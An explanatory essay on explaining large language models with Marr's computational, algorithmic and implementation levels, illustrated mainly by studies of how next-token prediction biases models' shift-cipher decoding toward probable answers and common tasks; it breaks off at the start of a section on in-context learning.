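# Explaining large language models with the methods of cognitive science at Marr's three levels

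## Marr's three levels and the methods used at each

Cognitive science studies the mind as a system that processes information. It took shape in the second half of the twentieth century, when psychologists, linguists and computer scientists began to explain thinking in terms of mental representations and the operations performed on them. David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who worked on vision, developed one of its standard frameworks. He held that a full account of an information-processing system has to cover the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

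Researchers now apply the same framework to large language models, the artificial neural networks behind chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Engineers wrote the training procedure, but training set the billions of numbers that determine what a model does, and nobody can explain its behavior just by reading those numbers. Psychologists face a similar problem in explaining the mind.

### Why Marr wanted more than behaviour and neurons

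By the early 1970s, the study of vision had two productive experimental traditions. Psychophysicists measured people's responses to controlled stimuli. For example, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler timed people as they decided whether two drawings showed the same solid shape. Response time increased linearly with the angle between the shapes, as though people were rotating a mental copy step by step. Physiologists recorded from single nerve cells. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that respond best to a small, dark, moving disc. Because the same disc makes an intact frog turn and snap, Barlow interpreted the cells as bug detectors.

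Marr at first shared the excitement over single cells. But his own theory of the cerebellum, which treated that part of the brain as a simple memory for motor skills, gave little help to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm, even if the theory was right. Similarly, finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would tell us that the cell exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build one from the cells that feed it. Marr concluded that physiologists were describing cells and psychophysicists were describing subjects, but neither group was explaining what it described. They lacked an analysis of the task. He compared this to studying flight, where feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

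The computational level describes what problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. Marr's example, in his 1982 book on vision, was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them, he argued, because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the items, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. These are the arithmetic rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr pointed out that together they define addition. The argument covers both what the machine computes and why, without referring to its machinery.

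The algorithmic level describes the representations a system uses and the steps it performs on them. A cash register, for example, might hold prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a column comes to more than nine. It could get the same total using binary digits with a different rule for carrying, or using Roman numerals, though that would take much more work.

The implementation level describes the parts that carry out the algorithm, such as wires and transistors in an electronic cash register or gears in an old one. A child who adds from right to left with a pencil may be following the same algorithm with very different materials.

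Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so that some phenomena call for an explanation at one level and not the others. An afterimage, the patch that lingers after a look at a bright bulb, is explained by the eye's hardware. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, and few people would accept an explanation of this that left out the drawing's two sensible readings in three dimensions. Marr had earlier counted four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

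### Building and training a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. A language model's input is text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token need not mean anything. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

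Today's large language models use a design called the transformer. It assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The heads in a layer work in parallel and can specialise, so one might link verbs to their subjects while another links pronouns to nouns. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

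A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Recording activations is roughly analogous to Barlow's recordings from the frog.

Training starts with next-token prediction. At each position in a text the network computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To generate text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. After a pass through what may be trillions of words, the result is a base model. Given "To be or not to", it will continue with "be", but Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe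 such a model as a highly capable completion engine that cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Developers therefore add post-training, which changes the pretrained model's behavior by training it further on demonstrations (such as sample conversations), preferences (such as people's ratings of rival answers) or rewards. A reasoning model goes through an additional stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward), after which it writes a long chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning text, before its final answer. This text may or may not be a transcript of the model's computation.

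In one sense, large language models are already understood at all three of Marr's levels. Keller and Eisenmann note that engineers understand the hardware down to its logic gates, the program is a known series of matrix multiplications, and the developers chose the training objective. Yet nobody can predict everything the trained model will do from these facts. A trained and an untrained copy of the same architecture run the same multiplications, but only the trained copy can answer a question. Explaining the difference requires describing what the weights have come to represent and compute.

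### Which methods go with which level

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) propose that cognitive scientists already have methods for finding such descriptions, and they sort these methods by Marr's levels. The table follows their scheme and shows the cash register example alongside.

| Level | Cash register | Language model | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
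| Computational | Addition, and why shoppers expect it | The training objective and the ideal way to meet it | Rational analysis; tests against axioms |
| Algorithmic | Decimal digits, with carrying | The representations and steps that the network acquired in training | Error patterns; similarity judgements; association tests |
| Implementation | Gears, or wires and transistors | Weights, units and circuits (groups of units that together produce a behaviour) | Probes; activation patching |

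Some would not put circuits at the implementation level, and *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (Angelou, 2025) calls Marr's whole scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to large language models.

Rational analysis means predicting a system's behaviour by working out the best response given its goal, environment and limits. The psychologist John R. Anderson developed it under Marr's influence. *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* sets out six steps: specify the goal, model the environment, assume as little as possible about computational limits, derive the optimal behaviour, compare it with experimental results, and revise if the predictions are wrong. The first three steps contain all the theory, and the rest are for deriving predictions and checking them.

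Anderson's main case was human memory, which he compared to a library's retrieval system. Neither can know for certain which item a query calls for, so the best either can do is estimate the probability P that a given item A is the one needed. Let C_R be the cost of missing a needed item and C_P the cost of fetching a useless one. An optimal system considers items in descending order of P and stops when

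P · C_R < (1 − P) · C_P.

To estimate P, Anderson used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence. Write H for the item's history of use and Q for the cues now present, with i standing for each single cue. Then

P(A | H, Q) / P(not A | H, Q) = P(A | H) / P(not A | H) × ∏ᵢ P(i | A) / P(i | not A).

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds that the item is needed, before any cues appear. Each cue multiplies these odds by how much more likely the cue is to appear when the item is needed than when it is not. The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which take the cues into account. The formula treats the cues as independent of one another, which Anderson offered as an approximation.

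The formula offers a new explanation of the fan effect, in which people who have studied many facts about "the lawyer" are slower to recognise any one of them. Anderson's earlier theory explained this by a mental mechanism in which each concept sends out a fixed amount of signal, so more links leave less signal for each. In the rational analysis, if there are n facts about the lawyer, each has a probability of about 1/n of being relevant when the word "lawyer" appears, so a well-adapted memory should give each fact a lower priority as n grows. Anderson had run an experiment in 1976 that separated the number of facts from the probability that the test would call for them, and found that the probability was what mattered. He accepted that the brain might work by spreading signals, but denied that this was the real explanation of the effect.

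Critics have complained that a theorist can always invent an environment to fit the data. Anderson partly answered this by taking his statistics from records of library borrowing and computer file use, though these are only proxies for the environment people live in. The complaint is somewhat weaker for language models. Ku and colleagues point out that the training objective is the one thing about these systems that people wrote down explicitly, and the environment is text, so anyone with the corpus can measure its statistics. But often only the developer has the corpus, and post-training adds goals besides prediction. An objective can also explain a model's tendencies without limiting its abilities. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that because pretraining minimises prediction error, a model only predicts tokens.

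Testing against axioms takes less work, because it needs no model of the environment. The researcher takes a formal system that defines coherent answers and looks for violations. In probability theory, P(A) + P(not A) must equal 1, and P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal 0. Ku and colleagues report that estimates from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, systematically violated these rules, much as people's do. Such violations establish that the answers are inconsistent with one another, but they don't identify the procedure that produced them. Ku and colleagues would look for that procedure at the next level down.

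At the algorithmic level, mistakes are often more informative than correct answers, because many procedures lead to the correct answer. A pupil who gets 21 + 35 right but answers 52 to 27 + 35 has almost certainly forgotten to carry. Marr relied on the same principle. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for combining the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human observers were their main reason for believing that the brain uses something like the second algorithm and not the first.

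Similarity judgements give evidence about representations. The experimenter asks how alike two colours are, repeats the question for every pair, and feeds the answers to multidimensional scaling, a technique that places the items in a space so that similar ones lie close together. Colours form a wheel, and musical tones form a helix because tones an octave apart sound alike. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions in a prompt. Ku and colleagues acknowledge an old objection from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued that human judgements break the rules of distance, for instance when people rate A as more like B than B is like A. The map may therefore be a convenient summary of the judgements but a poor guide to how the mind stores the items.

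Association tests look for links between concepts that a direct question might not reveal. People confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and the usual explanation is that confirming the second takes two steps, from canary to bird and from bird to flight. Researchers studying language models have looked at which words a model pairs together instead of response times.

Methods at the implementation level require access to the network itself. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the example of a probe that labels parts of speech in the sentence "The cat meows for dinner". If the probe labels this and other new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about parts of speech, whether or not the model uses it.

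In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's output shifts towards the answer for the first input, those activations help to cause the behaviour. Ku and colleagues compare patching to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control chosen neurons with light. They compare probing to the older practice of recording brain activity and looking for correlations.

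### Competence, performance and closed models

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. A speaker who breaks off in the middle of a sentence still knows English grammar. For language models, Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence of competence that further findings could overturn. A model that lacks an ability can pass a test of it because the test items were in its training data or because a superficial pattern correlates with the right answers. A model that has the ability can fail because the test also demands something else.

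Keller and Eisenmann review a dispute about whether a model's test results show what it is competent to do. Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs with stories such as one about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Someone who finds the closed bag should expect chocolate. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, passed stories of this kind. In 2023 Tomer Ullman altered the stories, for example by making the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, and in many variants the model still attributed the false belief. Ullman concluded that the model probably did not understand minds. In 2025 Pi and colleagues examined the kinds of errors models made on Ullman's stories. Many of the errors disappeared when the prompt stated what followed from the change, for instance that a person can see into a transparent bag. This suggests that,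 at least in those cases, the models failed more because of what they didn't infer about the bag than because they couldn't represent beliefs. Neither the original passes nor the later failures now look like strong evidence about whether the models can reason about beliefs.

Millière and Buckner recommend using new stimuli and careful controls, and also examining the internal mechanism. Outsiders cannot probe or patch the activations of many of the leading models, because the companies that train them keep the weights private. They can only send prompts and read replies, so behaviour is their only evidence, much as it was for psychologists before they could record from the brain. Ku and colleagues note that post-training makes even this evidence harder to interpret, because a model trained to give cautious answers may respond to a direct question in ways that reveal little about its internal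 associations.

Behaviour alone also leads to underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one explanation. A cash register that carries digits and one that looks up every sum in an enormous table would print identical bills. A similar problem arises in linguists' debate over whether language models can teach us anything about people. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to commentaries by Resnik and by Nair and Phillips, who cite Marr to argue that a model can match human behaviour at the computational level without supporting any conclusion about the algorithm or brain mechanism behind human sentence processing. The reply concedes that implementations differ in important ways and that researchers need to work out how to abstract away from the differences. Researchers who want internal evidence mostly use models with publicly released weights, and then have to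 ask whether the findings also hold for closed models.

### From learning systems to language models

Machine learning researchers first used Marr's levels to clarify their debates. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) thought that debates about deep learning were making little progress because the participants were talking about different things. One of their four case studies was the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari games. Its computational-level goal is to choose actions that maximise reward. Its algorithm is Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Its implementation includes the network's architecture, the optimiser and the stored experience from which the program learns.

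Hamrick and Mohamed then took up a common criticism, that the program does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. This could mean that maximising the score is the wrong goal if we want a system that understands objects, or that the particular kind of network inside the program is bad at representing separate objects. The two complaints need different replies, and people who do not say which one they mean will misunderstand each other. They also showed that the levels can be applied again inside a system. The network that processes the screen image is part of the game-player's implementation, but it also has its own goal, algorithm and implementation.

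Davies and Khakzar point out that this analysis describes the learning process. Q-learning is the procedure that trains the network, and knowing the procedure does not show what the trained network represents or what steps it takes to choose a move. They argue that without a way to interpret the network's internals, Marr's levels can be applied to the trained network only trivially, with the vectors as the representations and the whole run from input to output as the algorithm. In 2024 they claimed that probes, interventions and circuit analysis had become good enough to support a less trivial application.

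Ku and colleagues study the finished language model and also use behavioural methods, so their approach can be used on closed systems. They published the proposal in 2026 in a theme issue of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on world models. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) sorts theories of reasoning by Marr's levels but sets the implementation level aside.

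Ku and colleagues present a set of methods and illustrate them with examples, many of which come from their own laboratories and use models that developers have since replaced. Because they chose the examples themselves, the examples cannot show that Marr's levels work better than another way of dividing up the subject. A harder test is whether researchers can use an analysis at one level to predict where a model will fail, and Ku and colleagues think this is possible. If next-token prediction shaped these systems, they should do worse whenever the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

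## Shift ciphers: predicting errors from the training objective

A shift cipher disguises a message by moving every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Anyone who knows the shift can decode the message by moving each letter back, and this works for any text, including nonsense. But if next-token prediction has shaped language models as Ku and colleagues suppose, a model's accuracy should depend on how likely the message is as a piece of English.

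McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out this prediction in *Embers of Autoregression* and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ("Autoregression" means next-token prediction.) The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the scores below are evidence about how training shapes a model but a poor guide to what current models can do.

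### Why the probability of an answer should matter

A language model that receives a question has to find a probable continuation, which means an output with a high P(output | input). By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior here, P(output), is simply how probable the output is as a piece of text. P(input | output) is the likelihood, which measures how well the input fits that output. A perfect decoder would give every message except the right one a likelihood of zero, and the prior would then have no influence. But a trained network's estimates are rarely that exact. Some wrong messages keep a little likelihood, and the prior helps to decide between them and the right one.

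One of the test messages was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq", while the far more likely word "changed" would become "punatrq". Only one letter differs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model sees "punagrq" and gives "chanted" a likelihood of 0.9 and a prior of 0.001, and gives "changed" a likelihood of 0.1 and a prior of 0.02. Then

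- chanted: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009
- changed: 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0020

The total is 0.0029, so the wrong word, "changed", has a posterior probability of about 69%, even though the model's reading of the cipher favoured the right word, "chanted", by nine to one. With these priors, "chanted" would be more probable only if its likelihood exceeded about 0.95, leaving less than 0.05 for "changed". If the message had contained "changed" and the reading had favoured it by the same nine to one, it would have received more than 99%.

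GPT-4 did answer "changed". McCoy and colleagues made a set of such messages by replacing one word of an ordinary sentence with an unlikely word spelled almost the same. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

The equation describes the problem a model has to solve. A network could behave as though it followed Bayes' rule without calculating a prior or a likelihood. McCoy and colleagues make this point in a footnote, where they place their analysis at Marr's computational level. Other researchers have used Bayes' rule in a similar way to model in-context learning.

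The argument also implies that a model should do better on a common task than on a rare one of equal difficulty, because its likelihood estimates should be worse for tasks that seldom appear in its training text. Improbable inputs should also cause errors, but only where the model needs experience of that particular input, because networks usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected the input's probability to matter less than the answer's.

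### Probable and improbable answers

The experiments used eleven tasks, most of which a short computer program could do perfectly. The tasks were shift ciphers, a keyboard cipher, Pig Latin, reversing lists of words, sorting lists of words, moving misplaced articles, forming acronyms, counting, multiplying, applying a linear function and recalling the birthdays of public figures.

To vary the probability of the answers, the researchers used three sets of sentences. The first was 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news site. For the second, they used another language model to replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones. For the third, they shuffled the words in each sentence of the second set, and the result was barely English. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing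 own?" The researchers estimated the probabilities with GPT-2, an older model. They also checked that the enciphered versions of the three sets were about equally improbable as inputs.

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. GPT-3.5 also did better on ordinary sentences. In the larger study of five models and five tasks, the answer's probability had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in all but two cases. In those cases, Gemini 1.0 could not decode any of the ciphers, so its accuracy could not be lower for less probable answers, and Claude 3 formed rare acronyms about as well as common ones.

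Counting allows a simpler test, because the answer is a single number. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if there were 30 letters and 17% of the time if there were 29. In text, 30 is much more common than 29. Since small numbers also tend to be more common than large ones, McCoy and colleagues had to separate frequency from size. They chose numbers that were at least twice as common as their near neighbours, and compared accuracy on each with accuracy on the two numbers above and the two below, so that the average size was the same in both groups. The models still did much better on the common numbers.

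The input's probability mattered less, as expected. GPT-4 encoded 21% of probable sentences correctly and 11% of improbable ones, and in most tasks the input's probability had little or no effect. The exception was giving people's birthdays, where all five models did much better with names that were more probable as text. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so a model can only give the date if it has learned it.

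### Common and rare tasks

McCoy and colleagues estimated how often people use each shift by searching C4, a large public collection of web text. The most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the easiest to illustrate, Julius Caesar is said to have used 3, and people on online forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common than a shift of 12.

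GPT-4 correctly decoded at least half of the ordinary sentences at each of the three common shifts (1, 3 and 13), and fewer than 3% at every other shift. It scored 82% at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but 2% at a shift of 2. A person who had mastered shifts of 1 and 3 would be unlikely to fail at 2. When GPT-4 was given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 were also significantly better at a shift of 13 than at 12, though Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts and may have learned a more general method.

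At a shift of 10, GPT-4 turned a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. From the Bayesian argument, we would expect answers like this when a model can barely decode the input, because the prior determines the answer when the likelihoods are nearly equal.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 on several other pairs. "Boar Etruscan" is the researchers' made-up variant of Pig Latin, which uses the ending "-uv" instead of "-ay".

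| What varied | Task | Common or probable version | Rare or improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Answer | Move articles to their proper places | 83% | 2% |
| Answer | Form an acronym | 76% (common word) | 67% (rare word) |
| Task | Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
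| Task | Join one letter from each word | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Task | Apply a linear function | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (multiply by 7/5, add 31) |
| Task | Turn English into a play language | 39% (Pig Latin) | 13% (Boar Etruscan) |

The sorting task included number sorting as a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. If accuracy depends on frequency, GPT-4 should sort numbers about equally well in both directions. It scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

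These results are all comparisons, and McCoy and colleagues did not claim that any of the tasks was impossible for language models, so they mostly used plain prompts that did not ask for intermediate steps. When they asked GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but the same differences remained.

### Memory, probability and slips along the way

Another possible explanation for some of these results is that the model may have seen common words next to their enciphered forms during training and memorized the pairs. Musawi and Lu (2025) favour this explanation in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. In December 2024 they gave GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, English words and nonsense words to decode. At a shift of 3, it got 100% of the English words and 28% of the nonsense words right. At a shift of 9, the scores were 68% and 32%.

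Musawi and Lu's encoding results are harder to explain by a preference for probable answers. At a shift of 3, GPT-4o encoded 64% of the English items correctly but only 4% of the nonsense items, although the correct answer looks like gibberish in both cases. Familiarity with particular words and their coded forms would explain this gap. But such familiarity cannot easily explain why a model would read "punagrq" as "changed", or why it has trouble reversing a list when the result is not a normal sentence. Both familiarity and a preference for probable answers likely affect performance. Musawi and Lu had only 25 texts of each kind at each shift, so small differences in their scores mean little.

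In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) designed an experiment to separate the possible influences. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode single seven-letter strings, writing out one letter at a time before giving the answer. The strings ranged from words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and the researchers used all 25 shifts. A model that applied the rule exactly would score 100% on every type of string at every shift. One that relied on memory would do best at a shift of 13, and one that relied on the prior would do better on real words.

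A model could also apply the rule but make slips. Decoding a shift of n by moving back n places is the same as moving forward 26 − n places, so the shorter route takes min(n, 26 − n) steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. A seven-letter word then comes out right with probability

q^(7 × min(n, 26 − n)).

With q = 0.99, this gives an accuracy of 93% at a shift of 1, 43% at 12 and 40% at 13. Accuracy should then rise again as the shift approaches 25. At 13, accuracy should be high if the model relies on memory, because 13 is the most common shift, but at its lowest if errors come from slips, because 13 takes the most steps.

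All three models showed a mixture of effects. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and rose again towards 25. In a statistical model of its answers, the answer's probability, the shift's frequency and the number of steps all had significant effects. GPT-4 also made some systematic errors. At shifts between 20 and 23, it sometimes moved the right number of places in the wrong direction, as if it had mixed up the forward and backward routes.

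GPT-4's written steps showed how strongly the prior could affect its answers. At a shift of 13, it gave the correct answer for 70 of 100 common words and 26 of 100 nonsense strings. In 55 of those 70 successes, the letters in its chain of thought did not spell the answer, so it had made a mistake in the steps but still ended with the right word. This happened 19 times with nonsense strings. At a shift of 4, where the model had less to remember, it happened 34 times with common words and once with nonsense strings.

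GPT-4 needed the written letters, even though it often departed from them. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy dropped to about what it had been without any steps. It could also do the arithmetic, since it was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters. Given the distinction between competence and performance, its failures on the cipher are therefore weak evidence that it could not carry out the procedure.

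The training objective gives us reason to expect trouble with rare answers and rare shifts, but not to expect that a shift of 11 will be harder than a shift of 5, or that a model will move letters in the wrong direction. To explain those errors, Prabhakar and colleagues had to move from the computational level to the algorithmic level and propose a procedure.

### A reasoning model and the models that followed

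In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. If reinforcement learning had replaced the tendencies learned from next-token prediction with general procedures, the differences seen in the earlier tests should have disappeared.

The model was much better overall, but the answer's probability still affected its performance in all four tasks used to test for this effect. Its accuracy on the ciphers was 47% for the least probable answers and 92% for the most probable, a gap of 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

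The effect of task frequency was less clear. On the original pairs, o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions, often scoring close to 100% on both. Scores that high can hide a real difference (a ceiling effect), so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. They also combined rare shifts with improbable messages. The model decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well for the most probable messages, but did better at 13 for the rest.

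OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. The researchers could use these counts much as psychologists use response times when people make few errors. The model formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more for shifts of 12 than for shifts of 13, and tended to use more when the answer was improbable. For the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts were almost the same. Token count is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a model may have learned to check some kinds of answer more than others.

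Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these experiments on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Two later studies address related questions. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models on decryption problems and found that all of them made many errors with names in two of its ciphers. Names are often hard to guess from context, so the result fits the prediction, but error counts alone cannot show whether the models failed because the names were improbable or for other reasons.

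Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure a prior directly. They gave three small open models, two versions of Gemma 3 and one of Llama 3.2, strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced each one. A random string is no more likely to come from one shift than from another, so any consistent preference has to come from the model. They used the probabilities each model gave to the 26 possible answers (0 to 25) to estimate a single underlying distribution for that model, and none of the three distributions was even. Both Gemma models favoured a few small shifts, and the larger of the two had a strong peak that may reflect Caesar's shift of 3. Llama's preferences were more spread out.

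This suggests that some newer small models have uneven priors, but not that these priors cause decoding errors, because the models had nothing to decode. A preference for "3" might also have little to do with ciphers, since small numbers are common in all kinds of text.

A new test on a leading model would have to be harder than the old one, or rely on token counts as the o1 study did. It would also have to prevent the model from running code. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could execute programs did much better on their tasks. This is to be expected, because a program shifts letters the same way whatever they spell.

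### Is a purpose too easy to invent?

McCoy and colleagues call their method teleological, from the Greek word for a goal, and compare it to explanations in evolutionary biology. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, which helps explain why people, who walk on two, get back pain. Similarly, the tendencies a model acquired by predicting text may cause errors when someone uses it to decode a cipher.

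Biologists have long argued about explanations of this kind. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of inventing a useful purpose for every trait, when many traits are by-products. As with the complaint about Anderson's choice of environments, the objection is that a theorist whose explanation fails can invent another. McCoy and colleagues cite this criticism and accept that not every property of a language model will have an explanation in terms of its goal. Ku and colleagues mention that some researchers who use neural networks to model the mind similarly doubt that many aspects of human behaviour have a functional explanation.

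The cipher studies are less open than most evolutionary explanations to the charge of making up a story to fit the results. The models' training objective is documented, and the researchers measured how often tasks appear in a body of text instead of inferring it from the models' scores. They also predicted which wrong answers the models would give, that input probability would have a weak effect, and that there would be no effect for ascending and descending numbers. These predictions could have failed, which is a risk that people fitting an explanation to known results don't usually take.

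Some results did not fit the predictions. GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, although 13 is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mixture of documents, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. Some errors also had little to do with the general probability of the answer. When the correct answer was "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time", with a shift of 2, GPT-4 began "This decryption was engineered". "Decryption" is a rarer word than "decision", so the prior should have favoured the correct word. The researchers think the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding, made related words more likely. A next-token predictor might well behave this way, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the error.

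A more serious difficulty is that the results do not show that next-token prediction is the cause. Biologists can compare related species that face different problems. Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, relatives that depend much less on stored seeds. The study of language models had no such comparison, because next-token prediction was the main training objective of all five models. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. People also find probable sentences easier to process. The researchers suspect that people depend less on probability than the models did, but they did not give people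 the same tests.

The evidence therefore supports a broader claim than the one in the 2023 paper's title. Learning from the statistics of text biases a model towards common text and common tasks, and knowing this helps to predict its errors. These experiments cannot show whether predicting the next token has effects that other training objectives, such as filling in missing words, do not.

### Post-training as a second objective

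The models in the 2023 study had gone through post-training, but McCoy and colleagues left its effects for later work. They argued that next-token prediction makes up most of the training and so probably has more influence. This is a reasonable starting point, but a short period of training can change behaviour a lot, as the difference between a base model and a chat assistant shows.

If developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers, "chanted" gets the same reward as "changed" whenever it is the right word. The improvement on rare tasks in o1-preview fits this objective, and the remaining sensitivity to probability fits next-token prediction. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full analysis has to include every kind of optimisation a system has been through. The details of o1's training are not public, so they could only infer that it included a large amount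 of next-token prediction.

However, the theory could explain almost any result because it has two objectives to draw on. A theorist could attribute each success to reinforcement learning and each failure to pretraining, which is the same freedom that Gould and Lewontin criticized. To avoid this, the theorist has to specify how the objectives combine.

One case is easy to work out. Suppose developers reward correct answers but also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is the standard measure of divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, the ideal result is

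P_new(answer | prompt) ∝ P_old(answer | prompt) × exp(reward / β).

The old probabilities now act as a prior. In the invented example, the model gave "chanted" a probability of 31% when it was the right word. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.5, that rises to about 77%. When "changed" is the right word, its probability rises from just over 99% to about 99.9%. Accuracy improves, but the model still does better on common answers than on rare ones, much as o1-preview did. Without a penalty, the ideal model would always choose the right word, so any remaining difference would mean that training had not reached that ideal.

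A developer could test such an account by saving copies of a model at several points during reinforcement learning and giving each the same ciphers. If reinforcement learning gradually weakens the bias toward probable text that the model learned in pretraining, the accuracy gap between probable and improbable answers should narrow during training, especially on tasks that resemble the rewarded ones. If accuracy rises but the gap stays the same at every stage, even on tests hard enough to avoid a ceiling, something other than a weakening pretraining bias must be maintaining the gap. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may consider several chains of thought and prefer those that lead to a plausible answer, in which case reasoning could itself favour probable text.

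## Learning from examples in the prompt: Bayesian models and attention circuits

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. If a prompt consists of the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a large language model will probably continue with "Polish". The prompt contains no instruction to give nationalities. On its own, "Marie Curie was" could just as well be followed by "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw".

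In the cipher studies, the prompt named the task, and Bayes' rule helped to explain which answer a model gave. When a model learns from examples in the prompt, the task itself is uncertain. One influential explanation of this in-context learning is that the model infers the task by Bayes' rule, using a prior from pretraining. Other researchers have looked for the attention heads that carry out in-context learning, and it is not obvious how compatible the two explanations are.

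### Inferring the task

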